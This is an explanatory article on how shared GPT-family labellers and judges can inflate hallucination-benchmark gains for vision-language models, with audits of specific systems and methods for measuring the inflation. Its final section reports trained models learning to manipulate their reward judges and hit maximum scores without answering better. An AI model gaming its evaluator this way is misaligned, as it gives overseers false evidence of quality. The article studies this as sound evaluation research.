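# When the same model family labels the training data and scores the result: circular gains in vision-language hallucination benchmarks

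## Why the same model family both teaches and grades vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes an image and some text and answers in text. Many open VLMs follow the design that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used for its model, LLaVA. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, a small projection layer converts those features into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One source of error is that the language model has already learned from a great deal of text which words tend to go together, so it can mention things that usually accompany bread or beaches in writing even when they aren't in the picture.

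A hallucination is a statement in a vision-language model's (VLM's) answer that the image does not support. The standard example is an invented object, but a wrong colour, count or position is also a hallucination. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023), people corrected VLM answers by hand, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers.

Since 2023, a common remedy for hallucination has been to train the VLM on feedback from a stronger model, very often OpenAI's GPT-4 or one of its relatives. The VLM being trained is the student. The model that ranks, scores, corrects or writes its training responses is the labeller, and the model that scores its benchmark answers is the judge. Researchers have often chosen a labeller and judge from the same family. Some of the student's measured improvement may then come from writing more like that family's models, without describing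 images any more accurately.

### From one photograph to a training signal

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hallucination benchmark MMHal-Bench. One item shows a slice of toast with nothing on it and asks whether the jam on the bread is strawberry. LLaVA answered yes, while the human reference answer was that there is no jam. Benchmark items should stay out of training data, but this pair of answers illustrates how training would use such a case.

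In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the labeller supplies one good response, here the one about bare toast, and the student is trained to reproduce it without using the strawberry answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability it gives the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. Sun and colleagues add that whoever writes the responses has no information about what the student can make out in the picture, so copying them can teach the student to guess.

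Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. The labeller compares them and marks the bare-toast answer as chosen ($y_w$) and the strawberry answer as rejected ($y_l$). With $x$ for the image and question together, the loss on this one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

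$\pi$ is the student, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start the student and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the bare-toast answer becomes more probable relative to the strawberry answer than it was under the frozen copy.

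This formula does not include a check against the photograph. The fact that the toast is bare affects training only through the labeller's choice of $y_w$, and that choice also brings in every other difference between the two answers. In this pair, the chosen answer is also almost twice as long. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a chosen and a rejected response as a sum, $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$, where $Y_p$ is the behaviour that people actually prefer (such as being truthful), $Y_s$ is shallow bias (such as more frequent use of certain words) and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. Although one pair will not teach a student a habit of length or tone, thousands can if the labeller has the same bias each time. Yu and colleagues used human labellers, whereas Silkie, a student from December 2023, learned from rankings by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

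### What the judge has to go on

A simple program can score yes/no questions, but Sun and colleagues found that a VLM's yes/no answers sometimes conflict with its own detailed descriptions. They preferred open-ended questions, which are closer to real use but harder to score. A model can correctly describe a bare slice of toast in many ways, and string matching recognises few of them. People can judge all of these answers, but they have to be paid again for every new student model. A language model can grade them quickly and cheaply.

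MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, twelve for each of eight types (counting, spatial relations, objects that are not there, and so on). Sun and colleagues designed them so that a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA would hallucinate. Their judge was GPT-4, and since the public version then accepted only text, it received a written stand-in for the image. A worked example in the judge's instructions shows the format:

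- **Object list:** clothing, luggage and bags, man, building, woman, person.
- **Question:** where is this photo taken?
- **Human reference:** an airport in Houston, Texas, to go by a welcome slogan in the picture.
- **Answer to evaluate:** an airport, at the entrance of a terminal, though the image does not reveal which airport.

The example's verdict is "no hallucination" because the answer misses Houston but makes no false claim. However, the answer mentions the entrance of a terminal, which appears in neither the object list nor the reference. A person could check that detail against the photograph, but the judge doesn't have the photograph and has to accept it.

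The judge then rates the answer from 0 to 6. A rating of 0 to 2 means the answer contains a hallucination, and a rating of 3 to 6 means it does not. Within each band, more informative answers rate higher, and a 6 also requires good analysis or reasoning. The benchmark therefore yields a mean rating and a hallucination rate (the share of answers rated 0 to 2), and one can improve without the other. In Sun and colleagues' results, preference training raised a 7-billion-parameter student's mean from 1.76 to 2.05 while its hallucination rate went from 0.67 to 0.68, so the higher mean did not come from a drop in hallucinated answers. People supplied the preferences in that experiment, so a GPT labeller cannot explain the gap.

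Hallucination papers often report LLaVA-Bench next to MMHal-Bench, but it measures something broader. Text-only GPT-4 writes a reference answer from a textual description of the image. GPT-4 then judges both answers using the question and the description, giving each a single score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The student's result is its score as a percentage of the reference's score. Liu and colleagues meant the GPT-4 reference as an approximate upper bound, yet Sun and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter student later reached 110.1% on the reasoning questions. Because the judge doesn't see the image, the score above 100% presumably came from qualities that show in the text itself.

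A model can also improve on one of the two benchmarks without improving on the other. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning from human preferences raised a student's LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left its MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. They attributed the weak MMHal-Bench result to the student giving longer responses without hallucinating less.

### How the loop began in 2023

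Researchers first used GPT-4 because, as *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains, no strong multimodal teacher was publicly available. They therefore had to get training text about images from a model that accepted only language. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the captions and object coordinates of photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and prompted it to write as though it were looking at each picture. This produced 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 pieces of reasoning. The only new human annotation was a few hand-written examples.

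GPT-4 also did the grading. For the COCO half of LLaVA-Bench, the same pipeline generated 90 test questions about 30 images, and text-only GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and gave the scores. Training on the full data raised the student's score from 21.5% to 85.1%, though most of that gain probably came from the model learning to follow instructions at all. On a second set of 24 images, with descriptions written by people, LLaVA scored 67.3% against 38.1% for BLIP-2, an earlier VLM. We can't tell from these results how much of that lead depended on GPT-4 grading answers written in its own style, because no judge from outside the family scored them. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score one set of answers three times and got consistent results, but that doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

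Two months later, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), from a different group, applied the same arrangement to hallucination. Its dataset, LRV-Instruction, contains 400,000 instructions that GPT-4 wrote, again from captions and coordinates. Many concern things that are absent from the image or described with the wrong attributes, so that the student learns to answer "no". Ten annotators checked a sample of 500 and found 85% of GPT-4's answers acceptable.

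The group's metric, GAVIE, also relies on GPT-4. GPT-4 receives captions and coordinates for regions of the image, with a prompt telling it to act as a teacher, and rates each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for relevancy. The 1,000 test questions came from the same GPT-4-written pool as the training data and were checked manually. The VLM mPLUG-Owl scored 4.84 for accuracy before retraining and 6.58 after.

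Checks outside this loop mostly support a real gain. Three human experts also ranked the retrained student first. On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, its accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.86 when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 0.60 to 0.65 when they were objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture. GPT-4's scores also did not consistently favor models trained on its output. LLaVA, whose training text came from GPT-4, got only 4.36 for accuracy, compared with 5.93 for InstructBLIP, which learned from a wide range of public datasets.

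Yu and colleagues later had people mark hallucinations in answers to the MMHal-Bench questions. An LRV-trained model hallucinated in 78.1% of answers and LLaVA in 70.8%, the reverse of GAVIE's ranking. On a benchmark that checks image descriptions against object labels, the LRV model hallucinated far less than LLaVA (32.3% against 63.0%). MMHal-Bench and GAVIE use different questions as well as different graders, so the reversal doesn't prove that GAVIE's judge is biased, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the LRV model's lead on GAVIE as a general drop in hallucination.

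Researchers kept using the same model family to teach and grade after the scarcity that led them to do so had ended. *To See is to Believe* (2023) introduced training data that GPT-4V wrote with direct access to the images. For the test set of *MM-Instruct* (2024), GPT-4 generated the target answers and GPT-4V picked the better of two models' responses.

OpenAI has since retired the GPT-4 versions first used this way, but newer GPT models fill the same role. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of June 2025 for gpt-4-32k-0314, the version used in GAVIE, March 2026 for gpt-4-0314, and October 23, 2026 for gpt-4-0613. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and kept the MMHal-Bench instructions unchanged, still without the image, although changing the judge version can by itself shift scores. The paper's method involves no training and so no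 labeller, but anyone who trains on GPT labels and copies this evaluation is using the same model family to teach and to grade. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027.

### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a student trained on labels from one GPT model gains half a point on MMHal-Bench with another GPT model as judge. The student may make fewer false statements, which is what the score is meant to measure. Its answers may instead have become more like those the judge rates highly, in length, tone or the habit of adding analysis (which the MMHal-Bench instructions explicitly encourage). Or its remaining errors may be ones that both labeller and judge miss, so training doesn't correct them and the score doesn't reflect them. The half point can combine all three effects. Circular inflation is the part of the gain that exists only because the labeller and judge are related,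 and its size can't be determined from the score alone.

Blind spots are easiest to find where both models work from text. If the captions omit something, the labeller cannot teach it reliably and the judge cannot check it. The LRV group deleted every question about facial expressions because the captions in their image collection do not record them. The Houston photograph is a harder case. Sun and colleagues' student placed the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Houston has two major airports, and neither the object list nor the human reference identifies which one this is, let alone which part of it, so a text-only judge could not verify the answer, even though it may well be right.

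Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether answers from two models contained hallucinations. Yu and colleagues, using the same benchmark, concluded that GPT-4 could not detect hallucinations reliably because the written annotations are incomplete, so they used human judges instead. Both findings could hold if weaker models mostly make blatant errors and better ones err in details that no annotation covers, though neither group tested this. Giving the labeller or the judge the image removes the dependence on captions but does not make either reliable. In Yu and colleagues' human evaluation, 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers contained obvious hallucinations.

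## Finding out which models labelled the data and which scored the result

A GPT-4-class judge can inflate a gain in a circular way only if something connects it to the models behind the training data. Papers rarely state that connection in one place. Authors may describe the training data in the methods section and the judge in an appendix, and leave the origin of the questions to a different paper altogether. So the work starts with an audit, which answers five questions about each system:

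1. Who wrote the instructions (the questions and requests in the training data)?
2. Who produced the candidate responses?
3. Who ranked, scored or corrected those responses?
4. Who wrote the benchmark's reference answers?
5. Who scored the student's answers?

This order follows the text from the training set to the score. It also catches a GPT model that never ranked anything but did write the instructions or the references. The link between labeller and judge then falls into one of four classes:

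- Same model: one model did both jobs.
- Inheritance: one of the two learned from the other's outputs or started from its weights, possibly with a third model in between.
- Same family: the two are different models from one developer's line, such as GPT-4V and GPT-4.
- None known: nothing public connects them.

Researchers have used the three related classes as conditions in controlled experiments on text models. For vision-language models, readers usually have to work out which class applies from several papers.

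### Silkie from its instructions to its score

Silkie is a good first case because its makers documented almost every step. For its training data, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected 82,385 instructions covering about 67,000 images. GPT-4 wrote about two thirds of the instructions. These came from three collections, with SVIT and the original LLaVA data supplying 42,437 (52% of the total) and LRV-Instruction another 12,357. Most of the rest concerned medical images or images full of text.

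At least four VLMs, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answered each instruction. The pool included GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat, which was later trained on the resulting data, and four LLaVA models already trained on text written by GPT-4.

GPT-4V then labelled the data. It received the image, the instruction and four responses in a single request (to save money) and rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (agreement with the image) and ethical considerations. The procedure cost about 0.4 cents per instruction. Li and colleagues averaged each response's three ratings, paired up the responses to each instruction, marked the one with the higher average as chosen and discarded ties. Four responses give up to six pairs, and the full dataset has 399,400 pairs.

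Because the ratings are averaged, the chosen response may not be the more faithful one. A response rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, higher than the average of 4 for one rated 3, 4 and 5. Helpfulness and faithfulness ratings also had very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspected that how helpful a response seemed had influenced GPT-4V's judgement of its faithfulness.

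Training Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO produced Silkie, and the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02. GPT-4 judged the answers, according to the first version of *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Over 96 questions, a rise of 0.13 is about 12 rating points in total, roughly the same as four answers moving from 0 to 3.

In Silkie, GPT-4 wrote most of the instructions, and twelve models, including GPT-4V, wrote the responses. GPT-4V labelled the data, people wrote the references, and GPT-4 scored the result. The labeller and the judge therefore belong to the same model family.

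### GPT-4V's ratings of its own answers

GPT-4V was in the pool of responders, so it also rated its own responses. They averaged 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 3.90 for Qwen-VL-Chat. Almost all of the lead came from helpfulness (4.54 against 3.44 for LLaVA-1.5-7B) and visual faithfulness (4.60 against 3.58).

Some of GPT-4V's lead probably reflects better answers. In the human evaluation for RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues found hallucinations in 61.0% of answers from both LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, compared with 45.9% from GPT-4V. But we can't convert hallucination rates into rating points, so we don't know how much of the 0.75-point lead reflects quality. Both versions of the Silkie paper acknowledge that GPT-4V's dominance may stem from its role as annotator, through a bias toward its own characteristics and toward detailed responses.

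The self-rating matters because it determines whose text the student learns to imitate. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, a later Apple study by Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), puts GPT-4V's share of VLFeedback responses at about 37%. If four of twelve models were chosen at random to answer each instruction, GPT-4V would have written only about 8% of all responses. But it would have answered a third of the instructions and won most of those comparisons, so 37% looks more like its share of the top-ranked responses.

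To support the labels, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V's choices with those of human annotators. On 200 randomly sampled pairs, GPT-4V agreed with the annotators 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another at the same rate. (The 2023 version reported 83.1% on 100 pairs.) This is decent evidence that GPT-4V chose about as well as another person would. It's much weaker evidence against bias, because an agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Both rates could be 76% even if people disagreed with each other at random while GPT-4V's disagreements with them all favoured longer answers.

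The paper gives two examples in which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. The first instruction asked for the main objects in a picture of cows. GPT-4V rated a long, rambling description above a single sentence about a cow and a calf in a barn. The annotators thought the long description contained hallucinations, including ear tags, but GPT-4V's explanation cited the ear tags as one of the helpful details. In the second example, GPT-4V gave full marks for faithfulness to an answer denying that there was a white-framed clock on the wall, though all the annotators could see it. Training on that pair pushes the student toward denying an object that is there.

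Li and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-4V as a limitation, because it might favour verbose but inaccurate responses and so influence the trained model. They suggest trying other annotators. The same concern applies to GPT-4 as the judge. If it also favours detailed responses, the benchmark will reward the trained model for a tendency it learned from GPT-4V's labels.

### Rankings and rewritten text

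The audit should also record whether the labeller only ranked responses that the student produced, or wrote or rewrote responses for the student to train on. Training on the labeller's own words can inflate the score much more easily.

When the student samples two answers to a question and the labeller picks one, the choice carries at most one bit of information. Both answers come from the same model, so most stylistic differences between them are accidental. A labeller with a consistent bias can still pass it on over thousands of pairs, but only by selecting among answers the student already tends to write.

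When the labeller writes the chosen answer and the student's own answer is the rejected one, every pair contrasts the labeller's typical openings, sentence lengths and ways of hedging with the student's. The student can learn these habits along with the facts, and it can pick up phrases it would never have sampled by itself. If the judge comes from the labeller's family, it may well rate these phrases highly.

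In VLFeedback, GPT-4V wrote some of the responses it ranked, and it usually ranked its own above the others. Each pair also compared answers from two different models, rather than two samples from Qwen-VL-Chat.

Edited responses are harder to attribute to a model. For RLHF-V, annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments in responses of about 64 words, so the chosen and rejected versions share most of their wording and style. For POVID (2024), GPT-4V instead inserted mistakes into answers from the LLaVA training data, and the original answers became the chosen ones.

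Even small edits can leave a trace that a model can learn. Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset to predict which of two responses a labeller preferred. The one trained on POVID was right on 99% of held-out POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. The one trained on RLHF-V was right on 86% of held-out RLHF-V pairs but only 12% of POVID pairs. Both datasets are supposed to reward truthful description, so a model that had learned to recognise truthfulness should have beaten the 50% expected from guessing on both. Amirloo and colleagues hypothesise that the reward models had instead learned to tell original text from edited text, since the original is the preferred response in one dataset and the rejected response in the other.

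They also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the labeller's wording. They trained the student, LLaVA 1.6-7B, separately on two sets of 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback. GPT-4V wrote all the chosen responses in one set, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model generally weaker than the student, wrote them in the other. GPT-4 created the rejected responses in both sets by inserting errors into the chosen ones. Both the usual text-only GPT-4 and a GPT-4o judge with access to the image then scored the trained models on MMHal-Bench.

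| Author of the chosen responses | Text-only GPT-4 | GPT-4o with the image |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4V | 3.30 | 3.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.03 | 3.01 |

GPT-4V's wording led to a score 0.27 points higher than LLaVA's under the text-only judge, but only 0.01 points higher under the judge that could see the image. We'd expect this pattern if the labeller's wording raised scores for reasons that had little to do with the picture. The result is suggestive at best, because the judge model and its access to the image changed together, both judges come from OpenAI, and 96 questions is a small sample for a difference this size. Amirloo and colleagues also found that the text-only judge sometimes marked correct details as hallucinations because the reference didn't mention them, so its scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to style. GPT-4V had also ranked the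 chosen responses in both sets, so the experiment compares wording but doesn't test the influence of GPT-4V's rankings.

### Other systems

Other systems used quite different labellers. For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues asked people to compare responses sampled from the student and to put honesty ahead of helpfulness. HA-DPO used GPT-4 to find and correct hallucinations in image descriptions. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the proprietary labeller with an open one, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and in a second version used the student, OmniLMM 12B, to label its own samples.

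HSA-DPO used GPT models indirectly. According to the supplement to the conference version of *RLAIF-V* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4V detected hallucinations in 6,000 image descriptions, and their output was used to train a 40-billion-parameter detector. A 34-billion-parameter model then rewrote the sentences containing hallucinations. The student never trains on text written by GPT, but GPT's labels determine, through the detector, which sentences are rewritten.

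Newer systems often reuse older preference data and so inherit its links to the models that labelled it. *DA-DPO* (2026) trains on preference data from an earlier system, BPO, which built its pairs by distorting images or editing responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V data. *LLaVA-Critic* (2025) offers an open model trained to evaluate other models' answers and provide feedback for training them, so a single research group could easily use it as both labeller and judge.

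| System | Source of the labels | Kind of feedback | MMHal-Bench judge | Labeller-judge link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF (2023) | People | Ranking of the student's samples | GPT-4 | None known |
| RLHF-V (2023) | People | Corrected text | People for hallucination, GPT-4 for informativeness | None known |
| HA-DPO (2023) | GPT-4 | Corrected text | GPT-4 | Same model if the versions match, otherwise same family |
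| Silkie (2023) | GPT-4V | Ranking of twelve models' responses, GPT-4V's included | GPT-4 | Same family |
| POVID (2024) | GPT-4V | Errors inserted into GPT-4-written text | GPT-4 | Same family |
| HSA-DPO (2024) | Detector trained on GPT-4 and GPT-4V output | Text rewritten by another model | GPT-4 in the standard set-up | Inheritance |
| RLAIF-V 7B (2024) | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Ranking of the student's samples | GPT-4 | Probably inheritance |
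| RLAIF-V 12B (2024) | The student itself | Ranking of the student's samples | GPT-4 | None known |
| Students of *LLaVA-Critic* (2025) | LLaVA-Critic | Evaluations of responses | Whichever the user picks | Same model if LLaVA-Critic also judges |
| *DA-DPO* (2026) | BPO's edits and distorted images | Constructed pairs | GPT-4 | Same family wherever a GPT model wrote the chosen text |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) | People (RLHF-V data) and open models (RLAIF-V data) | Corrected text and rankings | GPT-4 | None known for the human labels, probably inheritance for the rest |
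| ReWEIGH (2026) | No labeller | None | GPT-4.1 mini | None |

A close link between the labelling model and the judge doesn't guarantee a higher score. When Li and colleagues ran the released models through MMHal-Bench, POVID raised LLaVA 1.5's score from 2.42 to 2.69, but HA-DPO lowered it to 2.24, even though GPT-4 had both corrected HA-DPO's training text and judged the results. Circularity may still have inflated HA-DPO's score, but by less than a real loss lowered it. The final column therefore identifies gains that need checking, but doesn't show which of them are false.

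Scores from different papers shouldn't be compared without checking the judge version. In Yu and colleagues' RLAIF-V paper, the same LLaVA 1.5 7B scores 1.86, HA-DPO 1.98 and POVID 2.08. LLaVA's scores in the two papers differ by 0.56, more than four times Silkie's gain, and HA-DPO improves on LLaVA in one paper but does worse in the other. Both papers call the judge GPT-4, but differences in judge version or in how the models generated their answers could explain the gap.

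"GPT-4" has become an even less precise description since then. *SHIELD* (2025) rescored LLaVA 1.5 with the latest GPT-4 in place of gpt-4-0314, MMHal-Bench's original judge. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies its judge only as GPT-4, while *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5. If a student model was trained on GPT-4V labels, all of these judges are at least from the same family as the model that labelled its data, so changing the version makes the score harder to reproduce but doesn't make the judge more independent.

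### Links that are easy to miss

Summary tables in other papers are a poor basis for an audit. Yu and colleagues list the feedback for both HA-DPO and POVID as "Rule", presumably because a fixed recipe produced the preference pairs. But GPT-4 carried out the recipe in HA-DPO, according to Li and colleagues, and GPT-4V did so in POVID, according to Amirloo and colleagues. Someone relying on the table would conclude that neither system had a link to the judge. The original paper's description of how each pair was built is a safer source.

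The label "human feedback" can also be misleading, though this usually matters less. GPT-4 wrote the conversations from which LLaVA-RLHF took its prompts. In the expanded RLHF-V dataset, LLaVA 1.0 produced 28.8% of the responses that people corrected, so some of the wording comes indirectly from GPT-4. In RLHF-V, that wording appears in both the chosen and the rejected response, so its effect largely cancels out. In LLaVA-RLHF, the student had already learned from GPT-4-written text before preference training began. That influence affects its scores both before and after preference training, so only a change in the influence could inflate the gain.

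An open labeller can still have learned from a proprietary model's output. RLAIF-V's stated aim was to improve students "without any human or proprietary model intervention". Yet its 34B labeller, LLaVA-NeXT (called LLaVA 1.6 in other papers), belongs to a line of models that learned from GPT-4-written data. Amirloo and colleagues note that the 7B version of LLaVA 1.6 had already seen one such collection, LLaVA-Instruct-150k, during fine-tuning. The 34B version very likely had too. Some of RLAIF-V's instructions also came from ShareGPT-4V, a collection of image captions written by GPT-4V.

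This puts RLAIF-V 7B in the inheritance class, but the link is weak. LLaVA-NeXT judged the student's own samples, so none of its wording entered the chosen responses. Yu and colleagues also filtered the pairs until chosen and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. The more plausible risk is a shared blind spot. If GPT-4's captions consistently left something out, LLaVA-NeXT may have learned to miss it, and a GPT-4 judge could miss it too.

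Reference answers need the same scrutiny as labels. Humans wrote the references in MMHal-Bench and GPT-4 wrote those in LLaVA-Bench, while RefoMB, a benchmark that the RLAIF-V team built, uses references drafted by models and revised by people. According to the *RLAIF-V* supplement, GPT-4V described each image in response to six different prompts, and GPT-4 merged the results into a draft. Human annotators then added details and corrected errors over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified each description. GPT-4 uses the finished descriptions, which average 706 words, to compare the student model's answer with one written by GPT-4V.

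The long descriptions seem to make the judge more reliable. When people reviewed 100 of its verdicts on each benchmark, they agreed with 96 on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench. Still, GPT models drafted the reference, wrote the competing answer and issued the verdict. Annotators correcting a fluent 700-word draft are more likely to fix a false statement than to notice an omission. If GPT-4V failed to mention an object and nobody added it, a student model that correctly mentions the object can be scored lower for it, while one trained on GPT-4V's preferences may have learned to leave it out.

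Undisclosed training data limits what this search can find. Yu and colleagues could only write "Unknown" for the source of GPT-4V's own feedback. Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data for Qwen-VL-Chat, the model that became Silkie, as "curated datasets", which doesn't settle whether it included GPT-written text. A judge from another company may also have learned from GPT outputs, either because its developer bought or generated them or because its training data included web pages containing them. "None known" should therefore come with the date of the check and a list of the documents consulted, so that someone else can revise it when a developer discloses more.

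## Defining the inflation and how to isolate it

An audit can establish that the labeller and the judge are related, but measuring how many points that relation adds to the score requires a second judge with no known link to the labeller.

Let $s_J(M)$ be the mean score that judge $J$ gives to model $M$'s saved answers. Both judges have to score the same saved answers, because a model may write something different each time it runs. The gain under judge $J$ is

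$$g_J = s_J(\text{after training}) - s_J(\text{before training})$$

The excess gain is the gain under the related judge minus the gain under the independent judge. It estimates circular inflation, but poorly if the independent judge is badly chosen.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A and B are unrelated model families, and each supplies a labeller and a judge. $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the same base VLM after training on feedback from family A and family B, respectively. Both judges score the base VLM, $M_A$ and $M_B$ from 0 to 6.

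| Invented scores | Base model | $M_A$ | $M_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Judge B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

$M_A$ gains 0.4 under judge A and 0.2 under judge B, so its excess gain is 0.2. A paper that used only judge A would report twice the gain measured under judge B.

For text models, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define the inflation with an inequality. $M_G$ is the model that generated the training data, $M_J$ is a judge related to it and $M_{J'}$ is an unrelated judge. Preference leakage occurs when

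$$\mathbb{E}\left[S_{M_J}(y_S \mid x)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[S_{M_{J'}}(y_S \mid x)\right]$$

where $S$ is the score a judge gives to the student's answer $y_S$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The definition also requires the unrelated judge to be comparably good at assessing quality.

The inequality compares scores for the trained student only, so a judge that scores every model higher could satisfy it. In the invented example, judge A scores $M_A$ 0.3 higher than judge B does, but it also scores the base model 0.1 higher. Comparing gains over the base model subtracts that 0.1 and leaves a difference of 0.2.

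Comparing gains doesn't remove a difference in skill between judges, which is why the condition matters. A judge that can't tell a truthful description from a hallucinated one will give the student the same score before and after training. It will measure no gain, so the student's entire real improvement will be counted as "excess".

The excess gain understates the total inflation in the final score if the base model had already learned from the judge's family, as LLaVA had. Li, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B that had not been instruction-tuned.

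### Two students and two judges

With one student, we can't rule out that judge A simply gives more credit than judge B for any kind of preference training. A crossed design deals with this by adding a second student. Both students start from the same base model and train in the same way on the same images and questions, but one gets its feedback from family A and the other from family B. Each judge then scores both students. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

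$$I = [s_A(M_A) - s_B(M_A)] - [s_A(M_B) - s_B(M_B)]$$

In the example this is $(3.2 - 2.9) - (3.0 - 3.0) = 0.3$.

To see what the subtraction removes, write each score as a sum:

$$s_J(M) = \mu + a_J + b_M + \gamma_{JM}$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $a_J$ is how high judge $J$ tends to score overall, $b_M$ is the part of student $M$'s score on which the judges agree, and $\gamma_{JM}$ is the part specific to that judge scoring that student. When we substitute this into $I$, each $a_J$ and $b_M$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the $\gamma$ terms remain. If judge A adds a bonus $f_A$ to $M_A$, judge B adds a bonus $f_B$ to $M_B$, and nothing else distinguishes the pairings, then $I = f_A + f_B$.

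The 0.3 is the sum of the two judges' favouritism, so reporting it as the inflation in $M_A$'s score would be a mistake. We can't split it between the judges using the four student scores alone, because bonuses of 0.3 and 0 give the same interaction as two bonuses of 0.15.

The base model's scores can split the interaction into an excess for each model. $M_B$ gains 0.3 under judge B and 0.2 under judge A, an excess of 0.1. Adding $M_A$'s excess of 0.2 gives the total of 0.3. But this split is more fragile than the total. If judge A had given the base model 2.9 instead of 2.8, $M_A$'s excess would be 0.1 and $M_B$'s would be 0.2, while the interaction would still be 0.3.

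The base model serves as a neutral reference here, so it is useful only if neither judge favours it. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI emotional companionship, applies the same idea to existing systems. It takes each judge's score for a conversation, subtracts the average from the other judges, and compares the result for the judge's own vendor with the result for systems unrelated to any judge. On Chinese conversations, GPT-5.1 scored its own vendor's systems 0.016 points above the other judges and the neutral systems 0.263 points below them, a double difference of 0.279. GPT-5.1 was a strict judge that was much less strict with its own vendor, which the 0.016 figure alone would not show.

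It's also important to compare different judges on the same student, rather than different students under the same judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open text models judge each other's answers, producing 9,312 judgments. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased (0.160) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.004). These figures correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers, so they mostly measured quality. When the researchers held the answering family fixed and changed the judge, all four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A VLM paper with a single GPT judge can only compare students under that judge, which is the comparison that failed here.

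### Where the inflation comes from

An excess gain can come from a judge's preference for familiar style, from errors that both the judge and the labeller miss, or from training that exploits the quirks of one judge. Swapping the judge reveals some of these better than others.

Li, Sun and colleagues attribute preference leakage to features such as style, format and wording, which the student model learns from the data generator and the related judge then scores more highly. The judge may score such text more highly because the text is easy for it to predict. Awuni and colleagues computed the probability each judge assigned to each answer, token by token. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family. Accounting for this difference shrank the same-family effect in their statistical model from 0.299 to 0.116. That doesn't prove that predictability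 causes the higher scores, because some other property could make an answer both more predictable and better.

A judge from another model family should expose a preference for one family's phrasing, but is much less likely to expose a preference for length or detail, which judges from many families may share.

**Quirks of one judge.** Training can also teach a model to produce whatever a specific judge scores highly, which is easy to detect by swapping the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train text models against small judges that had learned from a larger model's labels. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the larger model fell.

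When students were trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, their scores from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising too, but they achieved this by learning to manipulate the judge instead of answering well. One such student also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so this second check was not independent in the sense used here. We don't know whether a judge from another company would have detected the manipulation.

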